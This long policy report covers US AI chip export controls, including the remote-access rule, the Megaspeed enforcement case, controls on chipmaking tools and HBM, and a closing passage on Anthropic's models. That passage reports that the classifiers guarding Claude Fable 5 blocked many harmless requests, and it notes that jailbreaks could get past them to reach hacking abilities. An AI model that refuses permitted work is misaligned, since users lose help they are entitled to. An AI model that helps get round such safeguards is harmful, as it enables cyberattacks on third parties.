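| Destination | Treatment |
|---|---|
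| 18 allies and partners, including Japan, the United Kingdom and Taiwan | Exempt from the licence |
| Most other countries | Approval presumed, up to a national cap |
| China, other countries under a US arms embargo, and Macau | Refusal presumed |

Each country's cap was 790 million TPP in total from 2025 to 2027, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025). That was about 50,000 H100s. A government that promised to protect the chips could get up to double the cap. Small orders needed no licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) gives the limit for these orders as 26.9 million TPP a year for each customer, or about 1,700 H100s.

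Companies could also apply for authorisation to build data centres without a separate licence for each chip shipment. The universal version let companies from the United States and certain allied countries build almost anywhere, as long as they kept at least 75 per cent of their controlled chips in the United States and allied countries and put no more than 7 per cent in any one other country. The national version let companies from elsewhere, except the embargoed countries, build in named places up to a set size.

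The caps addressed both the smuggling and the renting out of chips by limiting how many each country could have. But they also applied to countries with no record of diversion, such as Israel, Poland and Switzerland. Those countries' governments and Nvidia objected.

Most of the rule required compliance from 15 May 2025. On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with the countries ranked below the closest allies. Megaspeed had increased its purchases in the six weeks before the deadline, according to The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?*. The four months' notice had given buyers time to stockpile chips, the risk BIS had cited in 2022 when it imposed chip controls without a delay.

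BIS did not publish a replacement for 18 months. In the meantime the administration negotiated with individual governments. President Trump announced AI partnerships with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the United Arab Emirates to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest Blackwell chips. At 54,000 TPP a chip, each company's allowance came to about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule would have set for a whole country over three years.

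The Emirates have kept their favourable position. Most shipments of advanced chips there need a licence, but The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that officials review applications with a presumption of approval, and that sales involving only certain pre-approved organisations need no licence. Negotiated deals let Washington ask for security measures in return for chips, but they are less predictable than a published cap, and other governments cannot easily tell what they would have to offer for the same terms.

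### The remote-access rule of November 2026

BIS released its replacement, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, on 16 November 2026. It took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026), written by lawyers after publication, confirms this date, although ETV Bharat had reported that the rule applied immediately. Several deadlines for companies run from the effective date.

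**The threshold.** An exporter needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows that they are going to a data centre that provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The test also covers companies whose ultimate parent is in one of those places. Dividing 12 million by the H100's 15,832 gives 757.96, so 757 chips fall just under the limit and 758 exceed it. National Law Review makes the same calculation for other hardware:

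| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 chip | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 chip (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 334 |
| B300 chip (Blackwell) | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B200 chips | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| Rack of 72 B300 chips | 3,888,000 | 4 |

This limit is low by industry standards. DeepSeek reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which have the same TPP as H100s and total 32 million TPP, or 2.7 times the limit. DeepSeek put the main training run at about 2.8 million chip-hours, so 758 chips would need about five months if they ran equally efficiently. The limit would therefore slow a training run of that size without preventing it, but the largest models of 2026 need far more computing power. A group of 758 H100s also draws only about one megawatt before cooling, well below the ten megawatts above which BIS told exporters in May 2025 to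 examine data centres closely.

**Linked data centres.** BIS adds together the computing power of separate sites that share work as a single system, even if only software connects them. An operator therefore cannot avoid the limit by dividing a large cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company could still rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected operators. That would work well enough for serving ordinary users, but training a large model across unconnected sites is difficult because the chips must constantly exchange results.

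An exporter must ask a foreign data centre how it screens its own customers, including whether anyone in a restricted country owns or controls them. National Law Review describes this as making sellers know their customer's customers. The checks also cover indirect use, which Holland & Knight says can include renting computing power to a Japanese company that is training a model for a Chinese one.

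BIS normally has to show that an exporter knew, or had strong reason to know, about a forbidden use. Under the new rule, BIS presumes that knowledge if the data centre cannot or will not answer, unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore have a reason to refuse customers who do not answer. Losing a supplier matters more to a data centre that wants to expand than to one that already has all the chips it needs.

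When a chip already installed abroad changes from a permitted to a forbidden use, BIS treats the change as a transfer that needs a licence, even if the chip isn't moved. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that this makes a foreign operator liable even if it had no part in importing the hardware. Data centres that already provide significant computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. WilmerHale adds that BIS has not defined "significant" or said which prohibition such a licence would exempt the operator from. The Legal 500 notes that BIS has also not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but receives no answer.

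Exporters now also need a licence to send advanced chips to any customer in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. Officials review each application individually and consider how well the country enforces its own export controls. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that there is an exception for recipients with American headquarters or an American parent, provided the exporter sends BIS monthly reports of what it shipped and to whom. The government can add more countries, which may already give others a reason to tighten their controls, since buyers in a newly listed country would have to wait for licences.

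**The exception for recommender systems.** A data centre may rent any amount of computing power to a Chinese company if the company uses it only for a system that ranks, filters or suggests products or content, and the exporter reports the arrangement to BIS. This spares the shopping and video services of companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance. A system that generates new content does not qualify. The exception will probably be hard to enforce, since the same chips can both rank videos and train a language model. An operator would need to monitor the customer's software, or at least its pattern of use, to tell these uses apart.

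The rule also tightens controls on foreign factories that make advanced chips for designers BIS has not approved. It does not cover data centres inside the United States, because chips there have never been exported. National Law Review concludes that the rule does not stop a Chinese company from renting chips in an American facility. President Trump has also revoked the Biden order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers.

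### Whether BIS has the authority

Export law gives BIS power over exports, re-exports and transfers of goods, software and technology, and renting out computing power involves none of these in the ordinary sense. The law firm WilmerHale thinks BIS is claiming more authority than before and doubts whether the Export Control Reform Act supports all of it. BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give it explicit power over remote access. The House of Representatives passed the bill in January 2026 (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*), but the Senate has not.

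The best defence of the rule is that it regulates the hardware. BIS already decides who may receive a chip and for what purpose, so it can make the export conditional on how the chip is used, and the operator agrees to those conditions when it buys American technology. This argument works well for future shipments but is weaker for a chip that a Malaysian company bought in 2024, when BIS's own advice was that its rules did not cover computing services.

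BIS also claims that the 2023 licence requirement already covered some rentals. That requirement applied to exports "for an entity" with Chinese headquarters, and BIS now reads the phrase to include a Chinese company that rents more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has advised companies that broke the rule under this reading to report themselves. National Law Review objects that BIS is in effect applying a new prohibition retroactively. Operators who relied on the earlier advice could make a strong argument in court, although those that need Nvidia's next generation of chips may choose to seek a licence rather than sue.

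### Megaspeed and the enforcement record

Megaspeed, which split off from a Chinese gaming company in 2023, became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia within about three years. Nvidia certified it as an official cloud partner in November 2023, four days after its sale to its current Singapore owner. In January 2024 Megaspeed agreed to rent computing power to a unit of Alibaba, which American policy allowed at the time. The Business Times values the Nvidia hardware Megaspeed has imported into Southeast Asia at about $2 billion. Its contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware total $13.3 billion, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes* (2026), so most of that hardware may never have arrived.

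American authorities suspect that some of the hardware went to China. Bloomberg, citing filings with Chinese regulators, has reported that companies linked to Megaspeed and its former executive Alice Huang installed smuggled Nvidia chips at a site in Shanghai. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says it complies with American export controls. No one has brought charges. Megaspeed's lawful rental business gave it a good reason to order large numbers of chips, so the size of its orders alone would not have exposed any diversion.

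The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its internal "no sell" list. Commerce agents and Singapore police inspected Megaspeed's premises that month and interviewed Alice Huang. BIS added Megaspeed to the Entity List only on 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the inspection. The listing binds every supplier of American technology, whereas Nvidia's list covers only its own sales.

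Officials and reporters disagree about the reason for the delay. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times allegation that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened. The Commerce and Justice departments said in a joint statement that the Justice Department took the lead after the June 2025 inspection and pursued a criminal case. Both accounts could be partly true, because a criminal inquiry does not prevent BIS from listing a company. House Democrats are now investigating whether Nvidia influenced the Commerce Department.

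The dispute also split the Cabinet. On 13 November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had still not listed Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China, and later backed Lutnick. BIS released the remote-access rule three days after Bessent's complaint, and its announcement credited the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. WilmerHale takes this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

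Trade diplomacy is a plausible explanation for the delay, because Megaspeed was not the only company affected. The Commerce Department had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). In June 2026 Reuters reported that the administration was holding off on listing DeepSeek, the Chinese memory maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies that officials had flagged as security risks. The government had the legal power to list them all at any time.

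In late November, BIS listed Megaspeed and six related companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. One of them, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is an Alibaba subsidiary that had lent money to Megaspeed's Malaysian arm. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted chips and intends to challenge the listing.

The listing may have a gap. Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* reports that Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that the listing lacks the usual footnote extending a ban to foreign-made goods that contain American technology. The omission could matter a great deal because Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. BIS disagrees, arguing that its existing rules cover advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

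By early December the Justice Department had subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness. Attorney General Todd Blanche told reporters that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Nvidia or its chief executive, Jensen Huang, according to Infobae's *El Departamento de Justicia de EEUU citó a Nvidia como testigo* (2026). Huang testified to House committees on 1 December. Representative Gregory Meeks said afterwards that Huang, who had previously said there was no evidence of smuggling, now accepts that some chips reached China, according to Novostimira's *Контрабанда чипів Nvidia до Китаю*. Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he wanted to "get to the bottom" of the matter, and Lutnick has agreed to testify to the same committee.

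### American operators abroad

American companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google run many of the large data centres outside the United States, so Washington can supervise some foreign computing power without relying on the host government. A court can order an American parent company to produce records or stop serving a customer. BIS can also punish the parent in its main market, which is a much more serious threat than any it can make against a small operator in Johor.

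The Diffusion Rule would have used this leverage heavily, letting approved American companies build abroad if they met security standards and limits on where they put their chips. The November rule uses it less. American operators avoid the licence requirement in the five new countries, and BIS gets monthly data on shipments to them. But they are not exempt from the 12 million TPP limit, so an American company that rents 800 H100s in Singapore to a Chinese customer needs a licence like anyone else.

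This leverage applies only to American-owned operators. Megaspeed was a local company, and a Chinese customer refused by an American operator can look for a local one. Local operators still need American-designed chips, so the US government can influence them through the supplier if the supplier asks the right questions and BIS checks the answers.

### What enforcement would need

Under the new rule, BIS will have to review licence applications, monthly reports and records of customer checks from dozens of countries. Its budget was about $191 million in the 2025 financial year, less than a tenth of the value of the Nvidia hardware that Megaspeed alone imported. The questionable approvals of H200 buyers in China are a bad sign for how well it will review the new filings. More staff would help with inspections abroad and with tracing ownership, though shell companies can change ownership faster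 than an investigator can follow.

Location checks would make diversion easier to detect. A trusted server sends a chip a random message, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so the chip can be at most 150 kilometres away for each millisecond the round trip takes. If a server in Singapore receives a reply in 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres, which excludes all of mainland China. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 25 milliseconds.

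Someone can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer without stealing its key. A late reply proves little, because slow networks also cause delays, and a chip that never replies may be broken or switched off. Officials would use the results to decide where to send inspectors. Timing replies would do nothing about renting, because a rented chip is where the exporter declared it to be.

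The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chips to carry such security features. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chipmakers, opposes the bill because it says the technology is untested, may be infeasible, and could reduce trust in American chips abroad (SIA 2026). The concern about trust has some basis, since China's internet regulator questioned Nvidia in 2025 about whether the H20 had hidden tracking functions. But foreign buyers who want American chips have few equally good alternatives, and a data centre with nothing to hide loses little by confirming its location.

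Other proposals in Congress would have the Commerce Department track AI chips and would let Congress review licences for sales to China. Gulf News reports that bipartisan export-control bills are heading for inclusion in the annual defence act, which Congress usually passes in December. Any bill, including the Remote Access Security Act, will have to be reintroduced if it does not become law before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

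## Chipmaking machines, memory and factories

China could ignore American limits on its buying and renting chips if its own factories made enough good chips. They don't yet, mainly because the machines and memory they need come from a few American, European, Japanese and Korean companies. The US government can give direct orders to only some of those companies, so it depends more on allies here than anywhere else in the AI supply chain.

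### Why machines are harder to replace than chips

The United States accounts for 41 per cent of the value added in chipmaking machines, and Europe and Japan for 24 per cent each, according to Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) figures cited by the American Action Forum. That leaves 11 per cent for all other countries, including China. These shares show where the work takes place, but they understate how much a buyer depends on single suppliers. A chip factory needs machines that print patterns, add layers, etch material away and find defects, and it stops if it lacks any one of them. Europe's share includes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML makes.

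The advantage of EUV follows from the formula for the finest pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

half-pitch = k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

Half-pitch is half the distance between the centres of neighbouring lines. Numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens can focus, and k depends on the quality of the process and cannot fall below 0.25. The best deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which came before EUV, use 193-nanometre light and have an aperture of 1.35. With k at 0.3, they print a half-pitch of about 43 nanometres. Standard EUV machines use 13.5-nanometre light and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives a half-pitch of about 12 nanometres at the same k.

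Despite the name, the finest wiring in a "7-nanometre" chip has a half-pitch of about 20 nanometres. An EUV machine can print it in one pass, but a factory with only DUV machines needs several overlapping passes, each of which takes time and adds a chance of misalignment. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that about 40 per cent of the chips on a wafer work with this method, compared with the usual 80 per cent.

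Machines are also much harder to smuggle than chips. An EUV machine travels in about 40 freight containers, and the supplier's engineers take months to install it. It then needs spare parts, repairs and software updates, so a supplier can make a machine it has already sold less useful by withdrawing support.

Controls on machines work more slowly than controls on chips, which limit what China can buy now. A factory can use a lithography machine for decades, so a ban on new sales limits what China can make several years from now without reducing what it makes today.

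### How American law reaches foreign companies

BIS can influence a foreign supplier through the foreign direct product rule and through its limits on Americans' work for Chinese factories. It can also claim control over foreign goods that contain enough American parts. These powers work to different degrees on the companies that matter most:

| Company | What the US can use | Role of the home government |
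|---|---|---|
| ASML (Netherlands) | American parts and staff | Licenses exports of its advanced machines |
| Tokyo Electron (Japan) | American technology and customers | Licenses exports of its advanced machines |
| TSMC (Taiwan) | American machines in its factories | Sets its own export and investment rules |
| Samsung and SK Hynix (South Korea) | American machines in Korea and China | Has left most of the restricting to Washington |

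BIS used the foreign direct product rule against Huawei in 2020. TSMC needed American machines more than it needed Huawei's business, so it stopped supplying the company that September. In October 2022 BIS required Americans to get a licence before supporting advanced Chinese chip factories, and ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

ASML's case also shows the limits of this influence. In October 2023 BIS claimed control over some of the company's older DUV machines if they contained any American parts. The Dutch government objected to a foreign agency deciding on Dutch exports, and in September 2024 it began requiring its own licences for the same machines. When BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to many foreign chipmaking machines in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had their own controls, but not South Korea or Taiwan.

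Samsung and SK Hynix make ordinary memory in China with American machines, so their plants there depend on US permission to import equipment. BIS withdrew their open-ended permission in August 2025 and then issued licences for 2026 only, so the companies must reapply every year. The November 2026 rule on remote access also affects Samsung's contract factories. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이형두, 2026) reports that the rule sharply cut back a fast track that chipmakers had used for orders from designers in third countries.

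### Where allies followed and where they lagged

The Dutch followed Washington most closely on EUV. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML an export licence for an order from SMIC. American officials lobbied against the sale, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), and the government let the licence lapse in 2019. ASML has never delivered an EUV machine to China. No other company could take the order, so one government's decision created a nearly absolute control. ASML lost little because it had plenty of other buyers.

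The United States restricted its own toolmakers in October 2022, but allied controls on DUV machines came later and covered less. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to follow in January 2023. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch rules in September, and both covered only the better DUV machines. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese companies accounted for about 15 per cent of ASML's equipment sales in 2022 and 40 per cent in 2024. It also gives an estimate that Chinese factories now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.

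More than half of those machines arrived after the Dutch restrictions began, so their narrow scope probably mattered more than the delay. Chinese factories can use some of the older machines to make advanced chips, but BIS and the Dutch government cannot easily tell from a purchase order which ones they will use that way.

### The MATCH Act

Congress is considering a bill to close that gap, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act. Its Senate sponsors introduced it in April 2026. Zhang (2026), in *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools*, describes how it would work:

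1. The administration would negotiate with allies for comparable restrictions.
2. After 150 days, or up to 240 with an extension, it would have to decide whether the talks had succeeded.
3. If they had failed and more delay would seriously harm national security, the Commerce Department would have to restrict the foreign equipment itself.

The bill explicitly covers immersion DUV machines, which put water between the lens and the wafer to print finer patterns. It would also require licences for repairs, software updates and other technical services at named Chinese factories, and set a policy of refusing those licences. Sponsors want Congress to add the bill to the annual defence act, but lawmakers had not decided as of early December.

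The case for the bill is that toolmakers should face consistent rules. American toolmakers already face stricter rules than their rivals, and each machine that ASML or Tokyo Electron sells in their place weakens the control and moves revenue abroad. SMIC also seems to have reached the limit of what its current machines can do. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, told Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the machines they have.

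The Dutch government has openly opposed the bill. Foreign minister Tom Berendsen told reporters in Beijing on 25 November that the Netherlands was focused on preventing its passage. People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Rob Jetten calling it "extremely unwise" and reports similar concerns from the European Union's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic. People's Daily is a Chinese state outlet and gains from publicising disagreement among American allies, but its account is consistent with what Berendsen told reporters.

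Part of the objection is financial. IO+ estimates that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk, and ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its revenue in 2026, down from 29.1 per cent in 2025. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argues that a wider ban would speed up Chinese competition. Bernstein estimates that Chinese suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China has grown from under a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. A wider ban would also affect products beyond AI, such as cars and household electronics, which use 28-nanometre chips. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips and needs DUV machines to make more.

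Hindustan Times seems to underestimate the bill's ban on servicing when it concludes that the bill would do little to slow China. Chinese factories rely on ASML's engineers to keep their machines running, so ending support could reduce existing factories' output within months, which no ban on new sales can do. The risk is that Chinese companies would learn to maintain the machines themselves. One lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that the Chinese company Shanghai Aishengna could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

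The bill's main weakness is that it would be hard to enforce if the Dutch refused to cooperate. BIS could threaten to cut off ASML's American parts, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel all buy their EUV machines from ASML, so carrying out the threat would damage the factories that make America's own AI chips.

### What Chinese factories now produce

Huawei is the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, and estimates of its output vary widely. Epoch AI calculates that it produced 800,000 AI chips in 2025, four times the maximum that Jeffrey Kessler of BIS gave Congress that June. Foreign parts may account for some of the difference. According to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*, Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million processor dies made by TSMC, despite the export controls. A die is a single piece of silicon, and Huawei's leading chip of 2025, the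 Ascend 910C, uses two.

Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Huawei chips, and the Wall Street Journal has reported that Huawei expected to ship the same number. The research firm IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips shipped in the first half of the year, according to *Доля Nvidia на китайском рынке ИИ-ускорителей рухнула до 34%* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 in the second half, over 60 per cent more than in the first. This is possible, since a new model was due late in the year, but 1.5 million looks nearer the top of the likely range than the middle.

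These chips are also slow. The Ascend 950, Huawei's best chip of 2026, has about half the computing speed of Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Epoch AI estimates that the 1.5 million chips are equivalent to 880,000 H100s, compared with 23 million for Nvidia's output in the same year. Huawei's output is therefore less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and at most 6 per cent within the estimate's uncertainty range. The conversion does not account for software, in which Nvidia is far ahead, so the difference in useful work is probably larger.

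Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, has said that the company lacks the capacity to meet demand even inside China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*.

SMIC, which makes most of Huawei's new processors, causes less of this shortage than its low yield suggests. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. A wafer is the silicon disc, 300 millimetres across, from which a factory cuts its dies. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and a wafer fits roughly 143 such dies. If 40 per cent work, each wafer provides 57 good dies, enough for 28 chips.

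Epoch AI's estimate includes 1.07 million Ascend 950s, which would need about 38,000 wafers, less than one month of SMIC's forecast capacity. The calculation leaves out packaging losses, and SMIC also has to make phone processors and chips for other customers. Even so, the estimate would have to be off by a factor of several before processor manufacturing became Huawei's tightest limit in 2026.

### Memory is the input that binds

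High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the biggest limit on Huawei's output. Manufacturers stack memory dies vertically and connect them to the processor through thousands of very short wires, and few companies can do this at scale.

Under the December 2024 controls, a stack of HBM needs a licence if its speed divided by its area exceeds two gigabytes a second per square millimetre. BIS noted that every stack then in production was above that limit. The foreign direct product rule extends the restriction to SK Hynix and Samsung because their factories use American machines. The restriction covers memory sold separately, not memory packaged with a processor, which is why Nvidia could ship HBM to China in its H20 processors.

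Chinese companies had prepared for the restriction. Epoch AI estimates that they had built up more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before it took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects the stock to run out in 2026. Its estimate of that year's production shows how Huawei has stretched its supply:

| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
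| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled foreign HBM | 80,000 |

Half of the chips lack high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which makes them less suitable for generating answers from a trained model. Of the 750,000 that have it, about two-thirds use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained by smuggling.

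Even the domestic figures in the table may be too high. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*, reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. Huawei says it uses its own memory designs but has not named the manufacturer. If Downing is right, more of the memory in the Ascend 950DT may be foreign than Epoch AI assumed, or Huawei may be making fewer of the chips.

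Prices also suggest a memory shortage. CNews' *Китай в полтора раза поднял цены на чипы для ИИ* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that Chinese AI chips became 20 to 50 per cent more expensive within two months as memory costs rose. Chinese companies were still getting HBM made by SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron through the grey market, at higher prices. Huawei now quotes more than 250,000 yuan, about $37,000, for the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's B300, which has almost seven times the computing speed, at $40,000.

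HBM may not remain the tightest limit. Epoch AI compares Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make from Chinese HBM alone, and separates the gap into two factors that multiply:

| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total gap in computing power | About 200 times | About 100 times |

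The gap in memory narrows because CXMT is expanding quickly. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to use 100,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2028, up from 30,000 at the end of 2026. But the gap in chip performance widens, because TSMC will keep moving to finer processes while SMIC cannot go beyond a 5-nanometre equivalent before 2030 without EUV. The memory controls therefore restrict Huawei most today, and the controls on machines will restrict it most later in the decade.

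Smuggling would make little difference. Epoch AI considered an implausibly large case in which Huawei smuggled in more than $40 billion of HBM in 2028, ten times what Chinese factories could supply. Huawei's output would still reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. Under an optimistic forecast for Chinese memory production, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. That would be well below Nvidia's output but much more than China's total official capacity in mid-2025, so Chinese developers could have far more computing power by then without catching up.

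### Subsidies, the Intel stake and tariffs

Limits on China do not reduce America's dependence on Taiwan, so Washington has used money and tariffs to bring production home. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion for factories and a 25 per cent tax credit, which Congress raised to 35 per cent in 2025. SIA's *2024 State of the U.S. Semiconductor Industry* (2024) counted more than 90 projects in 28 states, with nearly $450 billion of private investment.

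That total covers projects announced since 2020, when members of Congress first introduced the bill, so it includes some that companies announced before they could be sure of any subsidy. Chip output has grown more slowly. TSMC began volume production of 4-nanometre chips in Arizona in late 2024, and Nvidia showed the first American-made Blackwell wafer there in October 2025. Intel also started making chips in Arizona in 2025 with 18A, its most advanced process, mainly for its own products. TSMC initially had to send Arizona-made AI processors to Taiwan for packaging, the step that joins them to their memory.

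In August 2025 the government took a stake of about 10 per cent in Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share. The money came from grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The government has no seat on the board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. It can buy another 5 per cent if Intel gives up majority ownership of its factories, which discourages Intel from selling them.

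Washington's stake in Intel is a weaker way to increase output than the grants it replaced. It brought Intel little new money, and the deal removed most of the construction milestones that Intel had accepted in return for the grants. Washington gained a possible profit and some influence over a sale, but lost its contractual power to insist on new factories.

Tariffs have so far worked mainly as a threat. In August 2025 President Trump said he would put a 100 per cent tariff on imported chips but spare companies building in the United States. The 25 per cent tariff he signed in January 2026 covered only a small group of advanced chips and exempted those bound for American data centres, because a broad tariff would have raised the cost of AI hardware that American factories could not yet supply.

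That month Taiwan agreed that its companies would invest $250 billion in the United States. In return, companies building American factories could import chips tariff-free, up to a quota linked to the capacity they were adding. The tariff threat may have hastened such pledges, but factories take years to build, and companies also had subsidies and American customers to consider.

Most leading-edge production therefore remains in Taiwan. *Taiwan at the Core* (2026), a Taiwanese government publication, puts the island's share of the world's contract chipmaking at more than 78 per cent, but that includes older chips. For processors below 10 nanometres, SIA and Boston Consulting Group estimated in May 2024 that Taiwan had 69 per cent of world capacity in 2022. They forecast that its share would fall to 47 per cent by 2032, while the American share would rise from almost nothing to 28 per cent.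 TSMC said in 2025 that about 30 per cent of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would be in Arizona once it had completed all of its planned factories there. Nearly all the rest would be in Taiwan.

### China's rare-earth controls

China has a similar hold over materials that American companies need. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals, and makes nearly all of the strongest magnets that contain them. Car motors, missiles and chipmaking machines use these magnets.

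On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep new tariffs, China began requiring export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets made from them. Officials issued few licences at first, and China's magnet exports in May were about three-quarters lower than a year earlier. Ford closed a Chicago car plant for a week because it ran out of magnets. New mines and refineries take years to build, so American companies had no quick substitute.

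Washington responded by restricting other goods that China needed, including chip design software. It lifted those restrictions after talks in London in June, and China sped up its magnet licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also linked the July decision to allow H20 sales to the magnet agreement, so the administration had traded a chip control for a supply of raw materials.

The dispute resumed that autumn. On 29 September BIS extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, which made it harder to evade the list through subsidiaries. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and announced a rule much like America's foreign direct product rule. From 1 December, foreign companies would need a Chinese licence to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of their value. Beijing said it would review exports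 for making advanced chips case by case, a policy that could have affected ASML, TSMC and Samsung directly.

President Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff, then met President Xi Jinping in South Korea on 30 October. China suspended the October rules for a year but kept its April licensing system. The United States suspended its ownership rule for a year, halved the 20 per cent tariff it had imposed over fentanyl, and paused new port fees on Chinese ships. The long pause in Entity List additions that ended with Megaspeed also began that October.

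The United States kept its existing limits on chipmaking machines and HBM. China's leverage seems to have worked better against new restrictions than old ones, perhaps because Beijing could threaten retaliation before American companies and officials had adjusted to the rule. That leverage also gives allies a reason to hesitate over the MATCH Act. When the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, in September 2025, China blocked exports from the company's main packaging plant. European carmakers warned of stoppages within weeks, and the Dutch suspended their order in November.

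## Export controls on models served over the internet

Unlike chips, machines and magnets, a closed AI model does not have to cross a border before a customer abroad can use it. The model stays on its developer's servers, and the customer sends requests and receives answers through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. For years BIS advised companies that using software in this way was not an export. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department nevertheless ordered the American developer Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreigner used its two newest models. Anthropic turned both off worldwide within hours, and the department withdrew the order 18 days later.

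### The release and the letter

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards because Anthropic meant it for defensive security work, and only a small group of organisations in the company's Project Glasswing could use it. Fable 5 was for the public. Smaller AI systems called classifiers monitored its conversations and blocked requests that looked like hacking. Anthropic had set them to refuse in doubtful cases, so they also blocked many harmless requests. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) put the price at twice that of Anthropic's next most advanced model.

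Anthropic claims that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and nearly all human experts. A user who got past Fable's classifiers might therefore be able to use the same abilities. Anthropic had warned at launch that it probably could not prevent all jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

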